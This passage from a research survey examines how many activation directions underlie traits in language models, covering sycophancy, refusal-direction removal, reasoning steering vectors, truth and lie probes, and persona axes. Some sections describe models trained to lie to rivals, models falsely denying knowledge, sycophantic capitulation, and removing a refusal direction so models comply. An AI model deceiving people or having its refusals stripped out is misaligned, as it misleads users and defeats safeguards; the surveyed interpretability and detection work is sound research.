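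They argue that removal works only when a direction predicts capitulation well. The results fit that claim, but they come from only three models. In the third, Qwen 1.5B, the direction had failed the 0.70 test, and removing it changed the rate by −2.1 points (95% confidence interval −5.9 to +2.1). That interval includes the 4.8-point drop found in Qwen 7B, so removal could have had just as large an effect in Qwen 1.5B.

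Capitulation also depends on skill. The smallest Qwen model abandoned 17.9% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected only 3.6% of its wrong ones. The 14-billion-parameter version abandoned almost as many correct answers, 15.1%, but corrected 22.9% of its wrong ones. A direction that made a model less likely to give in would presumably reduce both kinds of change, and a model that never corrected its answers would not be more honest.

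### Several kinds of sycophancy

The results might also be weak because sycophancy is several traits. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to agree with users out of warmth, to flatter them for approval, or to give in to avoid conflict. They ran each instruction on the same 948 social situations and subtracted the activations produced by a neutral instruction from those produced by each sycophantic one.

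From layer 14 onward, a linear probe could perfectly tell the three kinds of agreement apart. An AI judge that saw only the answers, and had to choose among five conditions, was right 57.8% of the time. But the instructions differed, so the probe may simply have detected which one the model had received. When there were no instructions and only the situations encouraged different kinds of agreement, a probe still reached 96.7% accuracy. The situations also differed in wording, however, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be picking up regularities in the text.

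The three kinds of agreement shared a dominant direction and differed along weaker ones. This would explain why a single vector can make a model more or less agreeable in general, even if it can't select one kind.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the eight directions could produce flattery, warmth and conflict avoidance. For each behavior, they took the average change in activations, kept only the part within the eight directions, and added it to a neutral run. This recovered 98% of the shift for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. They added a single vector each time, so one direction was enough to induce nearly the whole shift for flattery.

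Removing the eight directions changed the model's predictions less than 7% as much as erasing the entire layer did. Steering dimensionality requires both inducing and suppressing a behavior, so by that definition these directions did not control sycophancy. Jain and colleagues think the model represents the behavior redundantly. That is plausible, but they removed the directions at only one layer and one token, so the rest of the network could have restored them. The usual test for refusal removes the direction at every layer.

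### Changing a behavior and producing it

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, compared refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each trait, they looked for two circuits, which are subsets of the connections between a model's components that can reproduce an effect by themselves. The first had to restore the activations' projection onto the trait's direction, and the second had to carry the effect of steering with that direction to the output.

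For refusal, both circuits were small. After the researchers erased the refusal direction throughout the model, 699 of 260,956 connections were enough to restore almost all of the projection. In a separate test, they disabled 3,000 connections, which turned a strong tendency to refuse into a strong tendency to comply. Then restoring only the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15, one number for each prompt token, recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal. The variable researchers use to control refusal therefore seems close to the one the model itself uses.

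Sycophancy gave a different result. Steering against it lowered the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 on a 100-point scale. A small circuit was enough to carry this effect, since the score still fell to 39.4 when the steering could act through only 2,998 connections. But a circuit of 14,656 connections was not enough to restore the projection to the required standard. Reproducing about 77% of the difference between sycophantic and ordinary answers, starting from the instructions that caused it, took almost 100,000 connections.

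They also replaced parts of a sycophantic run's activations with those from a run where the model had been told not to be sycophantic. Replacing the projection onto the sycophancy direction removed 30% of the model's preference for sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that projection removed 49%, and replacing both removed 81%. The direction affected the behavior, but most of the behavior didn't depend on it.

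A simplified example shows how a vector can control a behavior without being its main cause. Suppose the model's tendency to flatter is a weighted sum of its activations, $w \cdot h$. Let $v$ be a steering vector of length 1, and let $\delta$ be the change in activations when a prompt invites flattery. Steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the tendency by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$. The prompt changes it by

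$$w \cdot \delta = (w \cdot v)(v \cdot \delta) + w \cdot \delta_\perp$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the change perpendicular to $v$. Steering works whenever $w \cdot v$ is not zero, because a large enough $\alpha$ can compensate for a weak connection. But only the first term passes through $v$. If the prompt raises the tendency by 10 points and 3 of them come from the first term, a strong push against $v$ can cancel all 10, while removing the prompt's effect along $v$ cancels only 3.

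So successful steering doesn't reveal how many dimensions a model uses to produce a trait, and removal is usually the harder test.

The contrast between refusal and sycophancy comes from one model, and the tests differed. For refusal, the researchers erased the direction and looked for connections that restored it, but didn't trace how a harmful request normally leads to a refusal. For sycophancy, they also traced the full path from an explicit instruction, so the larger circuit may include much of what the model uses to follow instructions in general. Counting connections also doesn't measure dimensions, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu say their results don't determine the dimension of sycophancy.

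Some evidence suggests that sycophancy involves more than one direction. A vector applied while the model read the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behavior, and a different vector applied while it wrote the answer closed 21.0%. Together they closed 74.9%, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. However, the two vectors acted at different layers and on different tokens, so the added benefit may have come more from intervening a second time than from using a second direction.

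## Steering reasoning with a few vectors

The vectors for arithmetic could change a model's answers, but usually made them wrong. Other vectors make models better at a skill, sometimes by almost as much as retraining every weight. These skill-improving vectors are the strongest evidence against the claim that traits need fewer dimensions than skills.

### One vector in place of examples

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a model will usually write "small". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, computed a single "task vector" from a prompt with examples and found that, with this vector, the model could do the task on a new input without seeing any examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar effect to a small number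 of attention heads. Adding up those heads' outputs gives a "function vector", which can trigger the task even in ordinary text that looks nothing like the examples.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector works like one representative example. An example of an antonym shows the model which task to do, but the model must already know that "small" is the opposite of "big". The vector therefore selects a skill the model already has. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to trigger tasks in Gemma 3 models.

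### Training one vector per layer

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, tried to improve mathematical reasoning with vectors alone. They froze all of a model's weights and added one trainable vector $s_\ell$ to the output of each layer $\ell$:

$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + s_\ell$$

The model adds the same vector at every token $t$, whatever the problem. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this gives 131,072 trainable values, about 0.0016% of its parameters. The researchers trained the vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it put the correct answer in a box. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

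| Model | Before training | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

In six of the seven models, the vectors came within about a point of full fine-tuning or beat it. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered about 70% of the gain.

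Some of these gains come from learning the answer format. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% before training and 73.8% with vectors. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.9% for the same model without vectors, using a language model to grade the answers. Around 50 of the 73 points may therefore come from learning to box the answer, as with the 13-value adapter. That leaves more than 20 points unexplained by format, and models that started with respectable scores also improved.

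### Where a fixed vector falls short

Vectors also had limits on GSM8K, where they scored 5 to 7 points below full fine-tuning in three of the four models tested. A rank-4 LoRA adapter reduced those gaps to between 1 and 2.5 points. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and then tested on GSM8K, the adapter closed the gap. It scored 52.5%, compared with 45.2% for vectors and 52.1% for full fine-tuning. LoRA sometimes remained up to 3 points short of full fine-tuning, although Sinii and colleagues write that it always bridges the gap.

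The adapter has two advantages over a fixed vector. It can use four directions per layer, and it can change how much it adds at each token. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested these separately. Fixed vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output. Keeping one direction per layer but letting its strength vary from token to token improved performance at all four of the late layers tested. Adding the same number of parameters without letting the strength vary did not help as much. Allowing up to 16 directions improved performance further. So a fixed vector can fail because it adds the same amount at every token, even when a single direction could provide most of the improvement.

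They also tested a wider range of skills. They trained models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, coding or instruction following, then trained vectors to make the original models imitate the trained ones. One vector per controlled layer recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks. The vectors did much worse when the imitated model had been trained without reinforcement learning.

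As with refusal, the directions were not unique. On a science test, the model scored 67.5% with the first set of vectors that Cai and colleagues trained, and still scored 62.0% with an eighth set at right angles to the previous seven in every layer.

### How much one word can do

A vector in every layer is still many more than the single direction that controls refusal. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained one vector at a time, at one layer, which is as few as anyone has used to steer a trait. The best of these vectors raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on the six benchmarks from 14.3% to about 40%, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning.

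The vector for the last layer is the easiest to understand because no later layer processes it, so it can only make some words more likely and others less. It raised accuracy to 29.4%, achieving about half of the gain from full fine-tuning, mainly by making the model start its answer with "To". When the researchers instead added "To" to the end of every prompt, without the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points. That is about three quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning.

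"To" presumably starts a sentence like "To solve this problem, we first need to...", which commits the model to a worked solution. The word contains no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the extra problems.

Randomness explains another part of the gain. The starting score of 14.3% comes from sampling each word at random according to the model's predicted probabilities. When the same untrained model always picked the most likely word, it scored 24.8%, and adding "To" helped about as much as it did with sampling. With both changes and no training, the model would score about 35%, roughly 70% of the way to the fully trained model's score.

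The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the preferred opening word was "Step" and the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. Vectors in earlier layers also seem to do more than change the opening word. By the end of the network, their effects resembled one another but not the effect of the last-layer vector. For example, the second-to-last layer's vector made Qwen more likely to write "calculations" instead of "solution", which may stop it from finishing too early. Sinii and colleagues have not worked out how the middle-layer vectors, which help the most, improve performance.

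### Letting another model decide when to steer

Venhoff and colleagues asked what a base model lacks compared with a thinking model, meaning one trained to reason at length before answering. They suspected that the base model can already perform the individual steps, such as checking a result or backtracking, but doesn't know when to use them. To test this, they built a hybrid of the two models in three stages:

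1. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on sentences from the thinking model's solutions, which sorted them into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step.
2. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model toward what the thinking model would write at that point. A small extra network sets the strength.
3. To solve a new problem, both models read the text so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the thinking model's activations determine which kind of step comes next, and the base model continues with the corresponding vector added.

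With four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered on average 76% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model, across three mathematics tests. It steered only 5 to 12% of tokens. With four distilled models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, it recovered about 8%. (The paper gives 11%, which matches its results only if the average includes a fifth model with mixed training.)

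The distilled models often had a much larger lead over their base models, so the averages exaggerate the difference. The fairest comparison is between two thinking models that both started from Qwen2.5-32B and finished with similar scores:

| Training | Test | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
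| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| Distillation | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models. But the result agrees with what Cai and colleagues found when they tried to imitate models trained without reinforcement learning with vectors.

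The hybrid that reached 76% recovery needs the whole thinking model to run alongside the base model and choose when to steer and which vector to use. Picking the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20 and 28% in the two models tested. Steering at random moments cut it to 28% in the larger model and below zero in the smaller one. The result is therefore evidence only that the steps themselves are easy to trigger, and it doesn't show that reasoning has 15 dimensions. Fixed vectors are better evidence that a few directions are enough, since they work without a second model.

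### Is the skill small, or only the decision to use it?

These results could mean that reasoning itself is low-dimensional, or that the vectors change a disposition. A model that guesses at a problem it could solve step by step has the capability but not the habit of using it. Such a habit fits the definition of a disposition, because the model could do otherwise. On the second interpretation, a few directions control whether the model reasons carefully, while the mathematical computation that follows is still spread across the network.

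For fixed vectors, there is a simple argument that the second interpretation is at least partly right. Suppose $F$ is the rest of the network and $h(x)$ the activations for problem $x$. Adding the vector $s$ changes the output by

$$F(h(x) + s) - F(h(x))$$

The vector is the same for every problem, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. Anything specific to a problem has to come from $h(x)$ and $F$, which the frozen weights compute.

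Experiments support this. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly changes a model's choices at a few tokens where it was uncertain, and that a small adapter trained on 100 problems can reproduce the improvement. In *SKILL2STEER*, Li and Chen (2026) trained a network to turn written instructions for a skill into a small change to a model's activations. They tested it on a model that answered questions by searching a large collection of texts. With a change made from the right instructions, the model answered 46.6% of the simpler questions correctly, up from 37.0%. With a change made from instructions for a skill in an unrelated field, it answered 47.9% correctly. Whichever skill the instructions described, the change made the model search before answering and keep its answers short. This was only one kind of task, but it shows that a new habit can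 easily be mistaken for a new skill.

However, the second interpretation doesn't save the strong claim. If every skill that a vector can switch on counts as a disposition, no steering experiment could be evidence against the claim. Refusal also has a simple switch with a complex computation behind it, so it looks much like mathematical reasoning whether we count the dimensions of the switch or of the computation.

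There are two reasons not to treat the cases as equal yet. First, the reasoning results all come from adding vectors, whereas removing a single direction can also stop most refusals. The equivalent test for reasoning would remove a direction from a model that reasons well and check whether the model goes back to guessing. Second, fixed vectors aren't always enough for skills. *KV-Skill* (2026) reports that on one mathematics task, vectors trained with reinforcement learning did worse than a more flexible method, even with a vector in each of the model's 32 layers.

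### Steering toward a skill the model lacks

To separate the two interpretations, researchers could test whether steering can teach a model something it can't do. They might invent a board game, confirm that the model plays it badly under every prompt they try, and then separately train fixed vectors, a LoRA adapter of the same size and the full set of weights to play it well. If reasoning and other skills are low-dimensional, the vectors should do about as well as the other two. If vectors only select among existing abilities, they should do worse than the adapter on the new game, though not on a game that the model can already play well but rarely does.

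All the training would have to use worked examples, because a model that never wins gets no reward from reinforcement learning. The game would also have to be hard to teach with a written explanation. Otherwise, a vector might act like a hidden prompt that states the rules, which the model could follow using skills it already has.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment with image generators. Fixed vectors recovered 90 to 96% of the gains from reinforcement learning in six models, on abilities such as writing requested text inside a picture. A LoRA adapter of the same size had no detectable advantage. The researchers then tested models trained on example pictures to draw six fictional people the original model couldn't draw. Here fixed vectors recovered only 68 to 83% of the improvement in likeness, and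 an adapter of the same size did better.

This supports the idea that vectors are better at selecting abilities than at adding them, but a recovery of 68 to 83% is still substantial. The original model could already draw faces, so a new person may be largely a combination of features it could already draw. This task also used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so either the training method or the task's novelty could explain why the vectors fell short.

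## Probing for honesty, truth and bias

Researchers can also use directions to read a model's activations without changing them. They have trained linear probes that distinguish true statements from false ones with near-perfect accuracy, but a successful probe can't show that truth and honesty are one-dimensional.

### What a linear probe measures

To train a probe, researchers run a model on labeled examples, such as true and false statements, and record the activations $h$ at one layer. They then look for a vector $w$ that makes

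$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Here $\mu$ is the average activation, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this form and call $w$ the truth direction. The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe ranks the statements backwards.

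Training a linear probe on a yes-or-no label produces one vector, however many dimensions the model uses to store the property. Suppose a model marks true geography statements along one direction and true chemistry statements along a perpendicular one, and statements about one subject have no component along the other's direction. The sum of the two directions separates true from false in both subjects, so a single probe would work perfectly even though the model uses two dimensions. The same would hold for ten subjects stored in ten dimensions.

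A good score does show that the probe detected something in the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B and on a copy with random weights. All four scored 1.0 on the real model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the copy.

Three other tests provide better evidence about dimension. Researchers can train a probe on one kind of example and test it on another. They can erase the information the probe uses, train a new probe on what remains, and see what it can still detect. Or they can change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's behavior changes.

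### Erasing a concept

Erasure began as a way to remove bias from word embeddings. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction from the differences between pairs of words such as "he" and "she", and removed it from other words. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) examines this approach in three sets of embeddings. Removing the main direction eliminated most of the direct bias (how far a word lies along the gender direction). But associative bias (based on how close groups of words are to one another) remained spread over several more dimensions.

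In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, and repeats this on what is left. It can take many rounds, but that doesn't mean the concept has many dimensions.

Removing the one vector between the two classes' average activations is enough to keep a linear probe from predicting a yes-or-no label. Iterative projection instead removes the probe's vector, which usually points in a different direction, so the next probe can still detect part of the difference. The LEACE method (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) calculates the necessary change directly. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that iterative projection is not an ideal way to erase a concept. It is still useful for finding several directions that each predict the same label.

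### Truth, belief and honesty

If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so, its statement is false but honest. If it has learned that the capital is Canberra but says Sydney, it is lying. Truth is a property of the statement, belief depends on what the model has learned, and only the tendency to say what it believes is a disposition. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie when the model believes it to be false, and defines a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie.

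Many probes fail to separate these things. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that training labels usually record facts about the world, which a model may never have learned. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. Some probes that their developers presented as deception detectors had effectively learned to detect lies, although a model can also deceive people with true statements.

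*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe can be badly misleading. A prompt gave the model a secret value of 0 or 1, and rewards trained it to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. One version of Gemma 2 9B learned to answer every rival falsely. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which made it look as if the model had hidden or lost the truth.

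But with an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned either one. With a rival they are always opposites, so a score of 0.006 for detecting the truth is also 0.994 for detecting the expected answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, but they had about twice as many training examples and may only have detected a copy of the value in the prompt. The result shows that the truth was still readable, but not that the model believed or used it.

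Wording can also confound probe results. In one dataset that Al Zami and colleagues used, models falsely denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Of 139 lies from Llama 3.3 70B, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denied knowledge detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations.

To control for this, they compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." They tested directions computed from the model playing deceptive and honest characters. At the model's middle layer, these directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions.

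The researchers got better results with a "knowledge direction", which they computed by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identically worded honest replies in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. Detecting this kind of lie seems to depend on what the model knows, which a direction for deceptive behavior may not capture. Neither direction was a reliable detector. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught half of the lies in any model.

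### How well truth directions transfer

Ying and colleagues tested transfer more broadly, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They used five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level");
- logical, such as the conclusion of a valid inference;
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor");
- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong.

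They also built two datasets of lies. In the sycophantic one, the model abandons its own answer to a science question because a user who claims to be an expert prefers a different one. In the expectation-inverted one, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as a lie.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
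| Any one domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five types of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five types of truth | About 0.28 |

Poor transfer to the expectation-inverted data is partly a result of how the researchers defined the labels. True statements count as lies in that data, so a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0. The failure on sycophancy is more informative, because the model's answer contradicts what it said without pressure.

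Post-training seems to contribute to that failure. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Scores for the Qwen models dropped similarly only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly.

A probe trained on all the domains performed about as well as the best specialized probe in each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even though narrow training doesn't find it. This is correct if a truth direction is any direction that predicts truth, but the result doesn't show that truth is one-dimensional, because a combined probe can succeed by adding up separate features, as in the geography and chemistry example.

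They also compared the geometry of different probes. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probe vectors explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A modified version explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the expression is the correlation between those scores on the test data. It is not very surprising that two probes with highly correlated scores work on the same examples.

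The finding is still a warning about cosine similarity. Each activation vector had 8,192 numbers, but the activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Two probe vectors can therefore differ greatly in directions along which the activations hardly vary and still capture the same information. Vectors at right angles for different traits, like those for the five agency traits, may be less independent than they look.

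### The count changes with depth and difficulty

Bürger and colleagues had suggested that language models represent truth in two dimensions. One direction separates true from false in every sentence, while the other reverses when the sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that how much each direction explains depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. In the middle layers after that, the general direction dominated.

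A probe can therefore score well at a layer where it detects something other than truth. One trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 it scored close to 0 on negated statements, so it got them almost exactly backwards.

Transfer to negated statements also improves as models become more capable. Bao and colleagues found that it failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, although they counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

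Truth directions worked less well when checking a statement took several steps. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. They see task difficulty as a limit on truth directions, but they did not test whether the model could evaluate these statements correctly, and a probe cannot detect an answer that the model hasn't computed.

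### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues used erasure to look for truth directions that work in every domain and others that work in only one. They first applied iterative projection to all the domains together and extracted five perpendicular directions. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test where the model lies about insider trading. They then removed these directions, along with others that only some domains shared, and extracted four more for each domain. Most of these last directions predicted truth well in their own domain but were close to chance in the others.

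In a separate experiment, the researchers used LEACE to erase the information about one type of truth and then trained new probes. Probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on their own domain. They also transferred well to some domains but failed on others, depending on which type of truth the researchers had erased. The different types of truth therefore seem to use overlapping sets of directions. These results don't show how many directions there are, because the researchers chose how many to extract, and iterative projection can find several even when removing one would be enough.

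Surprisingly, steering with the specific directions on average increased Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right answer over a wrong one on factual questions, while steering with the general direction reduced it. Both effects were small, multiplying the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model says. If so, the direction that best detects falsehood across domains is a poor choice for making a model more truthful.

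### True, false and neither

Most truth probes treat true and false as opposite ends of one axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this assumption in 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," so a model can't have learned whether they are true. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false.

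They therefore trained three probes, each to separate one class (true, false or neither) from the other two. If true and false were exact opposites, the vectors for these two classes would lie on one line and have an effective rank of 1. The maximum for two vectors is 2. They measured 1.73 with a standard method and 1.93 with a new method that considers every token in the statement.

This rules out the simplest picture, but the second dimension may not concern truth. Suppose the model has one axis $t$ for truth and a perpendicular axis $u$ for unfamiliar names. The probe for true statements has to reject both false statements and unfamiliar ones, and the probe for false statements has to reject both true and unfamiliar ones. They might learn

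$$w_{\text{true}} = a\,t - b\,u \qquad\qquad w_{\text{false}} = -a\,t - b\,u$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, these vectors are at right angles and their effective rank is 2, even though truth has only one axis. A model's familiarity with a subject is a different property from truth, though it matters for honesty because it affects whether "I don't know" is a lie.

### Social and political bias

In much of the work on bias in current models, researchers choose the number of directions, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions the bias has. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) adapts the 2016 method to language models and uses one direction for each bias, such as gender or race. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) removes four directions from each selected attention head.

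Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, did estimate a number. They studied models that grade answers from 1 to 10, and added irrelevant cues to the answers, such as a claim that most reviewers had disliked them. A note that the author belonged to a negatively perceived group lowered the scores from Llama 3.1 8B by 0.94 points on average. (One of these notes called the author an extremist, so this isn't purely a measure of demographic bias.)

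For each of seven types of bias, the resulting changes in activations had three to five effective dimensions. But in the three types tested with steering, one direction was enough for control, as with refusal: steering along the main direction alone could make fair scores biased and biased scores fair. Steering with the vector for a different type of bias had less than half the effect of the matching vector, but several times the effect of a random one, so the biases seem to be partly shared.

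It is less clear whether political leaning has a single dimension. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe distinguished Republicans from Democrats with an AUROC of 0.945, while the difference between the two groups' average activations scored 0.715. Tam takes this gap as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions, but the trained probe is also a single vector, and it may do better because training can give less weight to directions in which tweets vary for other reasons.

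Tam's interventions are better evidence. Adding the direction could reverse the model's position on an issue. Removing it made some completions neutral, but others still leaned left or right, including one that described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care. Partisanship may involve other directions, or later layers could have restored this one, since Tam removed it at a single layer. The probe also learned to recognize other people's politics, which is a skill, whereas a political bias is a tendency in the model's own answers.

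*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the left-right axis with separate economic, diplomatic, civil and social axes. A single left-right probe did well on statements like its training data, but on statements from other sources it did worse than four separate probes, one for each axis. One political axis therefore leaves out some information. However, the researchers chose the four axes in advance and generated statements to fit them, so the experiment doesn't show that models use exactly four.

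The behavior may also be unstable. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that a model's apparent position on a political test can change with the language, prompt wording and answer format. So a direction extracted under one set of conditions may not represent a general political disposition.

### Predicting whether a model will succeed

Researchers have probed skills in a similar way, by predicting whether a model will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations after a model had read a trivia question but before it began to answer. One direction in these activations predicted whether the answer would be correct, including on other knowledge datasets. When models replied "I don't know", their activations tended to score low along the same direction.

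Similar probes work for mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics scored 0.85 on the MATH benchmark and 0.77 on GSM8K, where 1 is perfect. Linear probes did better than nonlinear ones on MATH in the two models compared. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for arithmetic. One successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that honesty is one-dimensional, since the same reasoning would imply that trivia and arithmetic are too.

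Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly don't locate the skill it uses to answer. A probe could predict mistakes from the size of the numbers or the obscurity of the topic. Even if it detects the model's confidence, that confidence is separate from the calculation. Erasing the direction the probe found might leave the model unable to predict which sums it will get wrong, but just as good at adding. To locate the skill, researchers have to disable or replace parts of the model and check whether it can still do the task.

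Probes can also be trained to predict the answer itself. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe did this poorly, while a logistic probe and a small neural network were right about 92% of the time. The linear probe presumably used a single direction for the value, whereas a logistic probe can use a separate direction for each possible answer. The number of directions therefore depends partly on how many labels the researcher chooses. Studies of traits usually use two, such as honest and dishonest, while the output of a skill can take many values. Comparing these probes would make skills look higher-dimensional than traits even if models stored both in the same way.

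## How many dimensions a model's personas span

Even if one direction controls each trait, a model with hundreds of independent traits would have a high-dimensional character. To count the dimensions of its character, researchers have to compare many traits or many personas, which are characters the model can adopt, each with a fairly consistent set of traits.

### Differences among 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, gave three open models 275 roles to play, including reviewer, bohemian and ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions in every role, under five instructions per role. An AI judge filtered out answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over the remaining answers to get one vector per role. Because the questions were the same for every role, the differences between these vectors mostly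 reflect the roles.

Some roles got two vectors, one from answers in which the model fully became the character and one from answers in which it still described itself as an AI. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model, and principal component analysis found the directions along which they varied most. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that 4 components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B, although these models' residual streams have thousands of dimensions. The number of components rises with model size, but the three models come from different developers, so size may not be the reason.

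The strongest component was nearly the same in all three models. It runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the model's default assistant character lies close to one end. The weaker components differed more between models. Gemma's third component, for example, had almost nothing in common with the third component in the other two.

Lu and colleagues call a closely related direction the Assistant Axis. They computed it by subtracting the average activation for fully played roles from the default assistant's average activation. This direction affects behavior as well as explaining variance. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, and stronger steering often made them write in a mystical, theatrical style.

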